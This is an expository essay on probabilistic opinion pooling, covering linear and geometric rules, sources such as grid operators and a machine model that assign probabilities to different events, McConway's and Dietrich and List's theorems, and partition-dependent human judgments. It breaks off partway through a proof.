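# Pooling human and machine probabilities when the two assign them to different events

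## Events, agendas and rules for pooling probabilities

Opinion pooling combines several sources' probabilities into one set of probabilities. It is needed whenever informed sources disagree and somebody still has to act or report. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) give the examples of a climate panel that must give its government a single assessment and a jury that must settle the facts of a case. In *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022) observe that the probabilities now come more often from sensors, models and data sets than from human experts. They add that no single pooling rule is best everywhere or universally accepted.

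The standard rules all assume that every source assigns probabilities to the same events. This assumption can fail badly when one source is a machine. For example, the operators of a power grid think in terms of outages, while a model trained on their sensor data may track some condition of the grid that nobody has a word for. The operators and the model then assign probabilities to different events, so formulas for averaging them do not apply.

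### Worlds, events and credences

A possible world is one complete way things might be, with only as much detail as the question needs. An event is a set of possible worlds, and a proposition expresses an event. For example, "there will be an outage tomorrow" expresses the set of worlds in which an outage happens tomorrow. "The lights will not stay on everywhere" may express the same event. An event can also exist without a sentence in any language that expresses it.

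Logical operations become set operations. The negation of an event contains all the worlds outside it, "A and B" contains the worlds in both, and "A or B" contains the worlds in at least one. Two events are logically independent if whether one is true never determines whether the other is, so that each of the four combinations (both, only the first, only the second, neither) contains at least one world.

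A partition divides the worlds into non-empty cells so that each world falls into exactly one cell. Rain and no rain form a partition of tomorrow's weather, and so do heavy rain, light rain and no rain. A Boolean algebra is a set of events closed under "not", "and" and "or", meaning that applying any of these to members of the set always gives a member of the set. A sigma-algebra is a Boolean algebra that is also closed under "or" applied to a countably infinite list of events. The two definitions are equivalent when the number of worlds is finite.

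A source's agenda is the set of events to which it assigns probabilities, and its credence in an event is the probability it assigns to that event. The pool also has an agenda. Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*, require only that an agenda contain the negation of each of its members. *Consensus in Motion* (2025) uses logical formulas instead of sets of worlds but includes the same condition in its definition. A source can meet this condition without making any further judgments, because if it gives an event 0.3, it has to give the negation 0.7.

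Dietrich and List illustrate such an agenda with three climate events: atmospheric carbon dioxide exceeds some threshold, there is a mechanism by which an excess makes Arctic summers ice-free, and Arctic summers are ice-free. Three yes-or-no features would make eight possible worlds, but the excess, the mechanism and remaining summer ice can't all occur together, so seven are left. The full Boolean algebra on these seven worlds has 128 members, while the agenda has only six, which are the three events and their negations.

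Credences can conflict even on an agenda this small. They are coherent if one can extend them to a function that obeys the probability axioms on the whole algebra that the agenda generates. (The axioms are that no probability is negative, that the set of all worlds has probability 1, and that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up.) Suppose that a source gives 0.9 to the excess, 0.9 to the mechanism and 0.5 to ice-free summers. By the axioms, the first two events must both hold with probability at least 0.8. Summers are ice-free whenever both hold, so ice-free summers must also have probability at least 0.8. The three credences are therefore incoherent together, although each is coherent alone.

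An extension is a coherent assignment on a larger agenda that keeps all the credences already given. Sometimes there is only one extension. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, describe a climate scientist, Xia, who gives 0.1 to a sea-level rise of less than 1 cm over the next ten years and 0.3 to a rise of between 1 and 2 cm. She has given no credence for a rise of more than 2 cm, but coherence requires it to be 0.6. If she had given only the 0.1, she could have split the remaining 0.9 between the two larger rises in any proportion, so there would be infinitely many extensions.

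How much coherence matters depends on what the pool is for. Elkin and Pettigrew would allow a pool that only summarizes incoherent opinions to be incoherent itself, but a pool that guides decisions, as the grid operators' pool does, has to be coherent because theories of rational choice take coherent probabilities as their input.

### Linear and geometric pooling

The simplest rule takes an average. Under linear pooling, which Dietrich and List trace to Stone in 1961 "or even Laplace", the pooled probability of an event A is

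P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A),

where P₁ to Pₙ are the credences of the n sources and the weights w₁ to wₙ are non-negative numbers that sum to 1. Suppose that the grid operators give 0.3 to an outage tomorrow, and that an outside forecaster who means exactly the same event gives it 0.6. With equal weights the linear pool is ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.45. The probability of no outage comes out at ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.55, so the two sum to 1 without further adjustment. On a shared agenda the linear pool of coherent sources is always coherent.

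Geometric pooling multiplies where linear pooling adds, and it starts from worlds. For each world ω one first computes the weighted geometric mean of the credences,

G(ω) = P₁(ω)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(ω)^wₙ,

and then divides G(ω) by the sum of these means over all worlds, so that the results sum to 1. The pooled probability of an event is the sum of the pooled probabilities of its worlds. In the outage case two worlds suffice, one with an outage and one without. Equal weights turn the geometric mean into a square root: √(0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.424 for the outage and √(0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 0.529 for its absence. These sum to 0.953. Dividing by that sum gives about 0.445 for the outage and 0.555 for no outage.

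Here the rules nearly agree, but they differ at extreme probabilities. If a source with positive weight gives a world probability 0, the geometric pool also gives it 0, whatever the other sources report. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) counts the lack of such a veto as a disadvantage of the linear pool. Whether a veto is desirable depends on what the 0 means, because a source that has never considered a possibility can easily seem to have ruled it out.

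The rules also require different inputs from each source. Linear pooling works one event at a time. The pooled probability of an outage depends only on the sources' probabilities for an outage, a property called event-wise independence. Geometric pooling requires the probabilities of all the worlds, or at least of the cells of a partition from which one can build every event on the agenda. Elkin and Pettigrew give the example of people who have credences only in a die landing on six, on an even number, and on a number less than four. That agenda contains no such partition, so there is no geometric pool, although one can still average their credences in each event.

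### Why the rules presuppose a common agenda

Both formulas need a credence from every source, so they have no value if a source has not assigned a credence to the event. Averaging only the available credences can give an incoherent result. Pettigrew (2022), in *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions*, gives an example with three mutually exclusive outcomes, one of which must occur. One source assigns them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Another assigns 0.2 and 0.6 to the first two and does not report on the third. Both sources are coherent, but averaging their credences in the first two outcomes and copying the first source's credence in the third gives 0.15, 0.5 and 0.5, which sum to 1.15.

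For some questions, assuming a common agenda is harmless. If the sources all estimate the same quantity, such as next month's price of a share, each can report a whole probability distribution by naming a few parameters, and that distribution covers every event about the quantity. Dietrich and List accept the full algebra as a plausible agenda in this setting. The survey by Koliander and colleagues covers only this setting, with all sources reporting on the same unknown number or vector. The paper on neural networks likewise defines both pools for agents with probabilities over a common set of outcomes.

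A committee that asks questions in ordinary language, by contrast, may want the probability of a blizzard and the probability of an interest-rate increase, but have no use for the probability of "a blizzard or an interest-rate increase". Dietrich and List point out that its members couldn't easily supply that probability either, because it depends on how the two events are correlated as well as on how probable each is. The number of such compounds also grows very fast. Two logically independent events generate an algebra of 16 events, and k of them generate 2 to the power 2ᵏ, so five generate more than four billion. Nobody will assign probabilities to that many events, and different people will leave out different ones.

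Pettigrew therefore regards differing agendas as the most likely case unless someone has asked every source the same questions. In published papers, for example, one author may report a probability for an event that another never mentions. *Combining the Opinions of Experts Who Partition Events Differently* objects to imposing a common list of events, because experts think about the same problem in different ways and forcing a common partition on them could make their probabilities less informative. A hydrologist who reasons in terms of river levels may have a well-founded credence about river levels but only a guess about insurance claims. Imposing a common list also assumes that each source can understand the questions.

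### How two agendas can differ

The differences are of several kinds, and they call for different treatment.

| Relation | Example |
|---|---|
| One agenda refines the other | One scientist has a probability for a sea-level rise of at least 60 cm by 2100; another has separate ones for 60–80 cm, 80–100 cm and more than 100 cm. |
| The agendas overlap | Xia has probabilities for a rise of under 1 cm and of 1–2 cm in ten years; her colleague Yoaav has them for 1–2 cm and over 2 cm. |
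| The agendas cut across each other | One forecaster divides tomorrow into frost and no frost, another into gale and no gale. |
| One source is silent on an event | A forecaster who knows that it may hail gives a probability for rain and none for hail. |
| One source is unaware of an event | A forecaster splits her credence evenly between rain and sun and has never thought of mist. |
| One word names two events | To one engineer "outage" means any loss of supply, to another the loss of a whole district. |

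A case can belong to more than one row. Xia is silent on the largest rise and Yoaav on the smallest.

Refinement is the mildest mismatch, because the scientist with the finer agenda can add up three probabilities to get one for "at least 60 cm", though her colleague cannot recover the three from the one. Under geometric pooling, adding before pooling can give a different result from adding after. The mismatch between Xia and Yoaav, whose agendas overlap, is also smaller than it looks. Yoaav gives 0.5 to the middle band and 0.4 to the top one, which commits him to 0.1 for the bottom band, just as Xia's credences commit her to 0.6 for the top. Closing both agendas under "not", "and" and "or" produces the same algebra. Frost and gales are a harder case. Any probability of frost is compatible with any probability of a gale, so neither forecaster's probability can be derived from the other's.

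A source's probability for an event may be missing because the source is silent or because it is unaware. A silent source is aware of the event but has not reported a credence in it, so its other credences can reasonably limit what the missing one could be. An unaware source has no concept of the event. Pettigrew's forecaster gives 0.5 to rain and 0.5 to sun. If we treat her as silent on mist, coherence commits her to probability 0 for it, since her other two credences already sum to 1. But she might well lower both if she became aware of mist. In a geometric pool, that spurious zero would make the pooled probability of mist 0, whatever the other sources reported.

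Biesel, McSwiggen and colleagues (2025) allow for this in *Topological Obstructions to Shared Priors* by giving each agent a probability function on the set of worlds it considers. They call two agents compatible if the agents agree on the conditional probabilities within the worlds that both consider. In their example, three people try to identify the metal in a sample. The first knows that it is grey, the second that it tarnishes, and the third that it is precious. The first gives silver a probability of 1/4 and the second gives it 1/5, but these two people are compatible because silver and iron are the only metals both consider, and given that the metal is one of those two, both put silver at 2/5.

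When one word names two events, people may pool their probabilities without noticing that the events differ. Suppose the first engineer, who means a loss of supply, gives "outage" a probability of 0.3, and the second, who means the loss of a whole district, gives it 0.1. The linear pool is 0.2, and nothing in the calculation reveals the mismatch. Averaging treats the two numbers as a disagreement, but the engineers may agree completely, because losing a whole district is one way of losing supply and so should have the lower probability.

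When two sources partition the same worlds differently, there are two natural choices of common partition. The common refinement consists of the non-empty overlaps between a cell of one partition and a cell of the other, and is the coarsest partition that refines both. The common coarsening is the finest partition that both refine, and is found by merging overlapping cells until every original cell lies within a single merged cell. Suppose one source divides possible sea-level rise into below 60 cm, 60–80 cm and above 80 cm, and another divides it into below 60 cm, 60–100 cm and above 100 cm. Their common refinement has four cells (below 60, 60–80, 80–100 and above 100 cm), and their common coarsening has two (below 60 and above 60 cm).

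Every source has a probability for every cell of the common coarsening, so the probabilities can be pooled, but the extra detail in each source is lost. The common refinement keeps all the detail, but neither source has a probability for every cell in it. The first does not distinguish 80–100 cm from anything higher, and the second does not distinguish 60–80 cm from 80–100 cm.

Constructing the refinement also requires knowing which combinations of one source's propositions with another's are consistent, because Pettigrew's worlds are all the logically consistent ways of making the propositions in the union of the agendas true or false. Working this out is trivial for centimetres of sea level, but it may be the hardest part of the problem when combining a proposition in English with an internal state of a machine.

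### The grid example

The operators of a power grid give probability 0.3 to an outage tomorrow (event O). A model gives probability 0.6 to the grid being in a certain internal state tomorrow (event R). The model learned in training to distinguish this state from others, but the operators have no name for it. The two sources have equal weight, and the operators take precautions if the pooled probability of O exceeds 0.35.

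In the example, O and R are logically independent because all four combinations of them are possible. The grid may enter the state and fail, or enter it and recover. It may also stay out of the state and still fail because an excavator has cut a cable, or stay out of it and run normally. So neither the operators' partition (O, not O) nor the model's partition (R, not R) refines the other. Their common refinement has four cells, and neither source has a probability for any of them. Their common coarsening has a single cell, the set of all worlds, to which everyone gives probability 1, so there is nothing to pool.

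It follows that the model's report alone permits any probability for an outage. Choose any number p from 0 to 1 and distribute the probability over the four cells like this:

| | R | not R |
|---|---|---|
| O | 0.6p | 0.4p |
| not O | 0.6(1 − p) | 0.4(1 − p) |

No entry is negative and the four sum to 1, so the assignment is coherent. The column for R sums to 0.6, the model's probability for R, and the row for O sums to p, which can range from 0, where an outage is impossible, to 1, where it is certain. A logical connection between R and O would have narrowed this range. The probability of O would have to be at least 0.6 if R guaranteed an outage, and at most 0.4 if R excluded one.

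Two easy ways of handling the report lead to opposite decisions. If somebody takes R to be the model's term for an outage and averages 0.3 with 0.6, the result is 0.45 and the operators take precautions. That would have been correct for the outside forecaster, who meant the same event as the operators did. If instead they keep each number for its own event, with O at 0.3 and R at 0.6, the assignment is coherent, but they take no precautions and the model has contributed nothing to the decision. Equal weighting doesn't settle the matter by itself, because the linear pool for O can lie anywhere between 0.15 and 0.65, on either side of the threshold, depending on which probability of an outage one attributes to the model. To narrow that range, someone has to supply linking probabilities, which are the probability of an outage if the grid is in state R and the probability of an outage if it is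 not.

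## Coarser and finer divisions of the same possibilities

When one source divides the possibilities more finely than another, one can add up its probabilities to match the coarser source. Someone must still decide how fine a partition to use for the pool. One can pool the probabilities of the small cells and then add them up, or add them up first and then pool. The order makes no difference under linear pooling, but it can make a large difference under geometric pooling.

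### One example at two grains

Suppose the grid operators now work with a model that forecasts outages directly, so both assign probabilities to the same three cells: tomorrow the grid has an outage (a), runs normally (b), or runs only on reserve power (c). The operators and the model have equal weight.

| | a (outage) | b (normal) | c (reserve) | not-a (b or c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
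| Model | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Linear pool, either grain | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Geometric pool on a, b, c | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Geometric pool on a, not-a | 0.38 | | | 0.62 |

The linear pool gives an outage 0.40 at either grain, because averaging two sums gives the same result as summing the averages.

For the geometric pool on two cells, the means are √(0.6 × 0.2) ≈ 0.346 for a and √(0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 0.566 for not-a, and rescaling gives an outage a probability of 0.38. On three cells, the mean for a is still 0.346, but the means for b and c are about 0.170 each and sum to 0.339 instead of 0.566. Rescaling now gives an outage a probability of 0.51, although neither source's probabilities have changed.

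The sources' disagreement inside not-a explains the shift. Given that there is no outage, the operators put 0.9 on b and 0.1 on c, while the model puts 0.1 on b and 0.9 on c. Splitting not-a multiplies its geometric mean by

√(0.9 × 0.1) + √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.6,

and 0.566 × 0.6 is the 0.339 just found. If the two sources had divided not-a in the same proportions, this factor would have been 1. For example, a model with (0.2, 0.72, 0.08) agrees with the operators that b is nine times as probable as c, and the geometric pool then gives an outage 0.38 at both grains.

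The factor can never exceed 1, so splitting one cell and leaving the rest whole either lowers that cell's pooled probability or leaves it unchanged. If the operators assign nearly all of their 0.4 to b and the model assigns nearly all of its 0.8 to c, the pooled probability of an outage approaches 1, though neither source puts it above 0.6. If a were also split into two kinds of outage on which the sources disagreed just as sharply, the two factors would cancel and the pooled probability of an outage would return to 0.38.

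Elkin and Pettigrew give an example in which two sources agree on the probability of no rain. Rodrigo gives 1/6 to heavy rain, 1/3 to light rain and 1/2 to no rain, and Stefan gives 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. The geometric pool gives no rain 0.5 when the partition is rain and no rain, but about 0.515 when it has all three cells. Their disagreement about how heavily it might rain therefore gives no rain a higher pooled probability than either of them assigned it.

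### McConway's theorem

A pooling rule has the marginalization property if dropping events from every source before pooling always gives the same probabilities for the remaining events as dropping them afterwards. The remaining events must form an algebra within the original one. Merging b and c, for example, reduces the eight events that a, b and c generate to the four that a and not-a generate.

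McConway proved in 1981, as Dietrich and List report, that this property is equivalent to event-wise independence. The smallest algebra containing an event A has four members: A, its negation, the set of all worlds and the empty set. A source's probability for A fixes its probabilities for the other three, so the pool on this algebra can depend only on the sources' probabilities for A. By marginalization, the pool on the large algebra must give A the same value, so that value also depends only on the sources' probabilities for A. Conversely, if the pooled probability of A depends only on the sources' probabilities for A, removing unrelated events does not change it.

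Very few rules satisfy this condition. In their 2017 paper, Dietrich and List set out the classic result for algebras with more than four events, which means at least three cells. On such an algebra, only linear pooling satisfies both event-wise independence and consensus preservation, the axiom that if every source gives an event probability 1, so does the pool.

Let D_A be the function that turns the sources' credences in A into the pooled probability of A, and let x and y be lists of credences with one entry per source.

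1. If every source gives an event 0, every source gives its negation 1. By consensus preservation the pool also gives the negation 1, and so it gives the event 0.
2. Take three mutually exclusive events A, B and C, one of which must occur, and let the sources give them x, y and 1 − x − y. The pooled probabilities must sum to 1, so D_A(x) + D_B(y) + D_C(1 − x − y) = 1.
3. If the sources give B probability 0, this becomes D_A(x) + D_C(1 − x) = 1. Exchanging A and B gives D_B(x) + D_C(1 − x) = 1. So D_A and D_B are the same function, and the same argument covers C. The pooling is neutral, and we can write D for all three.
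4. Now move B's probability over to A, so that the sources give the three events x + y, 0 and 1 − x − y. Then D(x + y) + D(1 − x − y) = 1. Comparing this with step 2 shows that D(x + y) = D(x) + D(y).
5. A function that adds up in this way and is never negative has to be a weighted sum of the credences. The weights sum to 1 because D equals 1 when every source gives 1.

The theorem requires at least three cells, because the argument relies on a third event to which probability can move. On the partition {a, not-a}, the geometric pool for an outage depends only on the sources' probabilities for an outage, so it passes the test, but it fails once there is a third cell. The theorem also requires the agenda to be an algebra. Other rules can pass the test on some agendas that are not closed under "and" and "or".

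Step 3 has an unwelcome consequence for specialized sources, because a rule with the marginalization property has to give each source the same weight on every event. One might want to trust the operators about outages and the model about the state of a grid that is still running. But taking a from the operators alone and b and c from the model alone gives 0.6, 0.08 and 0.72, which sum to 1.4. Dietrich and List acknowledge that it is plausible for weights to vary with the event, since nobody is equally good at judging everything, but such weights can break additivity.

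If consensus preservation is not required, Koliander and colleagues prove that the only rules for probability densities with the marginalization property are linear pools and a variant that also averages in a fixed distribution that no source reported. That fixed distribution can have all the weight, so a rule that returns the same answer whatever the sources report also has the property. The marginalization property is therefore not enough to recommend a rule.

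### Learning before and after pooling

Geometric pooling has a different advantage, which is that it is externally Bayesian. The result is the same whether all the sources update on a piece of shared information before one pools them, or one pools them first and then updates the pool. To update, one multiplies each world's probability by a number proportional to how probable the information would be in that world, and then rescales. Learning that an event has occurred is the limiting case in which the number is 1 for worlds inside the event and 0 for worlds outside it.

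Suppose everyone learns that b is false, so the grid will not run normally tomorrow. The operators' probability for an outage rises to 0.6/0.64 ≈ 0.94 and the model's to 0.2/0.92 ≈ 0.22.

| Probability of an outage after learning not-b | Pool, then condition | Condition, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Geometric | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The geometric pool is the same whether the sources update before pooling or the pool is updated afterward, because its weights sum to 1. If the multiplier for a given world is L, updating the sources first gives each source's probability for that world a factor of L, which the pool raises to the power of that source's weight. The product of these factors is L to the power of the sum of the weights, which is L. Updating the pool directly also multiplies by L, so the two results differ at most by a constant factor, which rescaling removes.

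Linear pooling has no such guarantee. Elkin and Pettigrew state a 1964 theorem of Madansky's for two sources. If the linear pool for X is the same whether the sources are pooled before or after learning E, then one source has all the weight, or the two agree on the probability of X given E, or they agree on the probability of E. In the grid example, they disagree on both probabilities. They assign 0.94 and 0.22 to an outage given not-b, and 0.64 and 0.92 to not-b.

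Marginalization and consensus preservation force the rule to be linear, and a linear rule is externally Bayesian for all possible credences only if it copies a single source, which is called dictatorship. Pennock and Wellman (1999), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, cite this impossibility result from Genest. Koliander and colleagues show that for probability densities, marginalization and external Bayesianity leave only dictatorship even without the consensus axiom.

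Marginalization singles out linear pooling more neatly than external Bayesianity singles out geometric pooling. Dietrich and List point out that some rules whose weights change with the sources' credences are also externally Bayesian and preserve unanimity. Further axioms can exclude these rules, such as requiring the ratio of two worlds' pooled probabilities to depend only on the sources' probabilities for those two worlds, but Dietrich and List consider such axioms technical and not compelling in themselves.

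### The case for each property

Both properties protect the pool from manipulation. Under linear pooling, nobody can change the pooled probability of snow in Dietrich and List's example by adding hail to the agenda. Under geometric pooling, somebody who wants the operators to take precautions could raise the probability of an outage from 0.38 to 0.51 by insisting on separate cells for normal running and reserve power. External Bayesianity prevents people from manipulating the pool by timing when they share information. Linear pooling lacks this property, so somebody who already knew that b was false could choose between 0.51 and 0.58 by deciding when to tell the others.

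Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that the second trick is a good reason to give up linear pooling. They imagine two people, Daniel and Fang, who are equally expert on horse racing. Daniel is confident that a horse called Sugar won yesterday's race, and Fang is confident that she did not. Both then read that she won. It seems right to give Daniel more weight now, because he made the better prediction. Raiffa showed in 1968 that pooling after the evidence matches pooling before it only if each source's new weight is proportional to its old weight multiplied by the probability it gave to the evidence. In the grid example, the weights become 0.64/1.56 ≈ 0.41 for the operators and 0.92/1.56 ≈ 0.59 for the model. With these weights, the linear pool gives 0.51 in either order.

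This reply is convincing if a source's weight represents the probability that the source has the right model of the world. Koliander and colleagues note that the linear pool has this form, with one model per source and the source's weight as that model's probability. On that reading, the 0.58 is a mistake caused by not revising the weights. But revising them requires knowing what probability each source gave to the evidence before learning it. A panel that sees only its members' latest reports lacks that information, but it can still use a geometric pool with fixed weights, which doesn't require it.

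The information behind the disagreement also matters. If the operators have good evidence against c and the model has separate, equally good evidence against b, an outage is the main possibility left. It is then sensible for a pool that considers b and c separately to raise the probability of an outage. The linear pool's 0.40 does not reflect this combined evidence.

For sources with separate evidence, however, Dietrich and List recommend multiplicative pooling rather than either averaging rule. Multiplicative pooling multiplies the sources' probabilities for each world, corrects for the starting probabilities that the sources shared, and rescales. If both sources started from 1/3 for each of a, b and c, the pooled probability of an outage is 0.68 on three cells. With b and c merged, the starting probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3, and the pooled probability is 0.43. The finer calculation is better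 here, provided the two bodies of evidence are independent given each of the three cells, because merging b and c discards what each source has learned about each of them. So demanding the marginalization property is a mistake when the sources have separate evidence.

When the operators and the model share the same evidence, the argument for the shift disappears, because their disagreement about b and c comes from reading the same data differently and gives no obvious reason to think an outage more likely. But Dietrich and List find external Bayesianity plausible under the same condition, so the two properties conflict in the same cases. The case for the linear pool is stronger if nobody can justify one partition over another, as often happens when the sources bring their own. The geometric pool is easier to defend if the partition is fixed and shared information keeps arriving.

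Dietrich and List have two further objections to event-wise independence. They find it odd that the pooled probability of "snow or wind" should depend only on the probabilities the sources assign to that compound, and not on those they assign to snow and to wind. They also object that a linear pool can make events correlated even when every source treats them as independent. In an example from Pennock and Wellman, two sources treat two events as independent, with one assigning 0.5 to each event and the other assigning 0.8 and 0.6. The equal-weight linear pool gives the events probabilities of 0.65 and 0.55, whose product is 0.3575, but gives their conjunction 0.365.

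The geometric pool keeps these two events independent, but Dietrich and List note that no non-dictatorial linear, geometric or multiplicative rule preserves every independence judgment on which the sources agree. They also question whether a rule should preserve judgments that are accidental rather than based on insight into causes. The correlation is therefore a weaker reason to reject linear pooling than it first appears.

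### How the partition changes human judgments

The marginalization property keeps an event's pooled probability the same across partitions only if the sources' probabilities for that event also stay the same, and people's often don't. For example, asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities, while asking which day will be the hottest suggests seven. Someone who knows nothing about the weather might start from 1/2 for Sunday with the first question and 1/7 with the second, although the event is the same.

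Fox and Clemen, in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005), report that people's probabilities are biased toward equal probabilities for whatever events the analyst lists. They call such probabilities partition dependent. They propose that a typical assessor starts with an "ignorance prior", which gives every listed event the same probability, and then adjusts it too little. Since analysts have considerable freedom in what they list, they can influence the answers without intending to. Maximum-entropy rules, which spread probability as evenly as the known constraints allow, similarly depend on how the possibilities are divided.

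*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* begins from a psychological model that combines a person's underlying support for an event with a term for the prior belief. In a simple version, the probability that a person reports for one of n listed cells is

(1 − λ)s + λ/n,

where s is the probability that the person's evidence supports and λ, between 0 and 1, is the pull of the ignorance prior. With λ = 0 the partition has no effect, and with λ = 1 the evidence has none.

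Suppose the operators' evidence really supports 0.6, 0.36 and 0.04, and take λ = 0.3 for illustration. The model still gives an outage a probability of 0.2, and we pool linearly with equal weights.

| Cells offered to the operators | Their probability for a | Their probability for c | Linear pool for a |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, not-a | 0.57 | not asked | 0.385 |
| a, b, c | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| a, b and four kinds of c | 0.47 | 0.23 (total) | 0.335 |

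If the operators take precautions when the probability exceeds 0.35, as in the earlier grid example, they take them when the list has two or three cells but not when it has six. With six cells, the total probability they assign to reserve power rises to almost six times what their evidence supports, only because the list mentions it four times. The calculation keeps the model's probability at 0.2, although a language model's answers may also vary with the wording and the partition.

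This is consistent with McConway's theorem, because marginalization concerns the same probability functions restricted to fewer events. The operators gave an outage a probability of 0.57 on two cells but 0.47 on six, so their two-cell answers are not a restriction of their six-cell answers. The linear pool averages whatever they report, so an agenda setter who can't influence the pooling rule can still influence the probabilities that go into it.

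The bias can also create spurious disagreement. If two operators have the same evidence, but one divides the possibilities into two cells and the other into six, they will report 0.57 and 0.47 for an outage. Adding up the second operator's other five cells doesn't remove the disagreement, because they total 0.53 for no outage, while the first operator gives 0.43. Asking every source about the common refinement would at least make their answers comparable. But the common refinement has at least as many cells as any source's own partition, and often many more, so using it can inflate the probabilities of improbable events that it splits into many parts.

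One possible remedy is to ask questions in which the bias cancels. *Interior Additivity* aims to reduce partition dependence, and the simple model above suggests one way to do this. If we put every question in the form "this event or not", the ignorance prior adds the same λ/2 = 0.15 to each answer. The operators then report 0.57 for a, 0.402 for b and 0.822 for "a or b". Subtracting the answer for b from the answer for "a or b" leaves 0.42, and subtracting the answer for a leaves 0.252, which gives the correct 5 to 3 ratio of a to b. Subtraction won't remove the bias, though, if the pull of the ignorance prior varies from one question to the next.

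Another approach is to give a reason for choosing one partition. *How Many Alternatives?* (2009) challenges the assumption that there is a single privileged and complete partition, and considers how a rational agent's preferences might determine the choice. On this approach, the operators would use outage and no outage, because their precautions depend only on whether there is an outage. A maintenance crew that has to prepare for reserve running would choose a finer partition, and could then give the outage a different probability than the operators do, even with the same evidence.

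## Pooling on sets of events not closed under "and" and "or"

McConway's theorem applies to Boolean algebras. Its proof needs three mutually exclusive events, one of which must occur, and many agendas contain no such trio. For example, the climate panel's agenda contains only the excess of carbon dioxide, the mechanism, ice-free summers and their negations. Any two of these events can occur together unless one is the negation of the other, so no three are mutually exclusive.

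Such agendas are common because people often have no use for compound events or cannot supply their probabilities, as with the blizzard and the interest-rate increase. Dietrich and List do not treat the mechanism as a compound of the other two climate events, though it may look like one. If it meant only "no excess, or ice-free summers", it would be true whenever there was no excess, which isn't what a climate scientist means by a mechanism.

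For sets of events not closed under "and" and "or", Dietrich and List keep event-wise independence and ask which pooling rules also preserve agreement among the sources. The answer depends on how closely the events are logically connected and which kinds of agreement the rule must preserve.

### Four properties of agendas

An agenda is nested if one can pick an event from each event-negation pair so that the picked events form a chain, each containing the next. For example, rises of more than 20 cm, more than 60 cm and more than 100 cm form such a chain. The grid agenda {O, not-O, R, not-R} is not nested, because O and R are logically independent.

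The second property is non-simplicity. A set of events is minimal inconsistent if the events cannot all occur together, but the rest could if any one were removed. An agenda is non-simple if it has such a set with at least three members (and not uncountably many). The climate agenda is non-simple because the excess, the mechanism and "not ice-free" form a minimal inconsistent set. The grid agenda is simple because its only minimal inconsistent sets are {O, not-O} and {R, not-R}.

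The third property, path-connectedness, is defined in terms of conditional entailment. An event A conditionally entails B if A guarantees B once we assume some further events on the agenda. To exclude trivial cases, these assumptions must be consistent with each of A and not-B. In the climate agenda, the excess conditionally entails ice-free summers, given the mechanism. An agenda is path-connected if a chain of conditional entailments leads from every contingent event (one that is neither impossible nor certain) to every other. Dietrich and List's example is the agenda of all bounded intervals of numbers and their negations. "Between 0 and 1" entails "between 0 and 3", which entails "between 2 and 3" given "between 2 and 4". The climate agenda is not path-connected, because ice-free summers conditionally entail no other event on it.

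An agenda is partitional if it contains three or more non-empty events, exactly one of which holds in each world. An agenda with the events outage, normal running and reserve running is partitional, but an agenda for ranking three alternatives, with events such as "x ranks above y", is not.

| Agenda (with negations) | Nested | Non-simple | Path-connected | Partitional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-level rise above 20, 60 and 100 cm | yes | no | no | no |
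| O and R | no | no | no | no |
| Excess, mechanism, ice-free summers | no | yes | no | no |
| Pairwise rankings of three alternatives | no | yes | yes | no |
| Outage, normal running, reserve running | no | yes | yes | yes |

Among agendas with at least one contingent event, every path-connected agenda is non-simple, and every non-simple agenda is non-nested. A Boolean algebra with more than four events is non-nested, non-simple, path-connected and partitional, while one with four events has none of these properties.

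### Three consensus conditions

The weakest condition is consensus preservation, familiar from the result for algebras. It protects unanimous certainty only about events on the agenda.

Consensus compatibility also covers events that are outside the agenda but in the algebra the agenda generates. The sources have reported no credences for these events, but if each source's credences can be extended to give a particular event probability 1, it must be possible to extend the pooled credences in that way too. Dietrich and List defend this as a precaution, because all the sources may privately be certain of the event, and the pool should not rule that certainty out.

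Conditional consensus compatibility is between the two in strength. Dietrich and List motivate it with a group whose members are all certain that there will be a famine if there is a civil war. The pool should preserve this certainty, but if "famine and civil war" is not on the agenda, nobody has reported the credence needed to calculate the conditional probability. The condition therefore applies to any finite list of pairs of events on the agenda. If each source's credences allow it to be certain of the first event given the second in every pair, the pooled credences must also allow all these conditional certainties together.

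On a Boolean algebra the three conditions are equivalent, so the differences between them appear only once the agenda omits compounds.

### The six theorems

Each theorem assumes event-wise independence. A neutral rule applies the same function to every event. All linear rules are neutral, but so are some nonlinear ones.

| Theorem | Agenda | Consensus condition | The rule must be |
|---|---|---|---|
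| 1 | non-nested | consensus compatibility | neutral |
| 2 | non-nested | conditional consensus compatibility | neutral |
| 3 | path-connected | consensus preservation | neutral |
| 4 | non-nested, more than four contingent events | consensus compatibility | linear |
| 5 | non-simple, more than four contingent events | conditional consensus compatibility | linear |
| 6 | path-connected and partitional | consensus preservation | linear |

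A weaker consensus condition requires stronger logical connections between events. For each of the first five results, if an agenda is outside the stated class, some rule satisfies the axioms without being neutral (or, for theorems 4 and 5, linear), although Dietrich and List prove this only for finite agendas in theorems 3 and 5.

Theorem 6 is not tight, because some agendas that are not partitional also force linearity. But partitionality cannot simply be dropped, because Dietrich and List construct a non-linear rule for an agenda that is path-connected but not partitional. In the grid example, that agenda would consist of O, R, "O if and only if R" and their negations. They leave open which condition should replace partitionality.

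### Why one function must serve every event

The proof of theorem 3 shows how conditional entailment connects the pooling functions for different events. D_A is again the pooling function for A, and x is a list of the sources' credences. Applied to the climate agenda, the argument is as follows.

1. Choose one world with the excess, the mechanism and ice-free summers, and another with the mechanism but neither of the other two. Let source i give the first world probability xᵢ and the second 1 − xᵢ.
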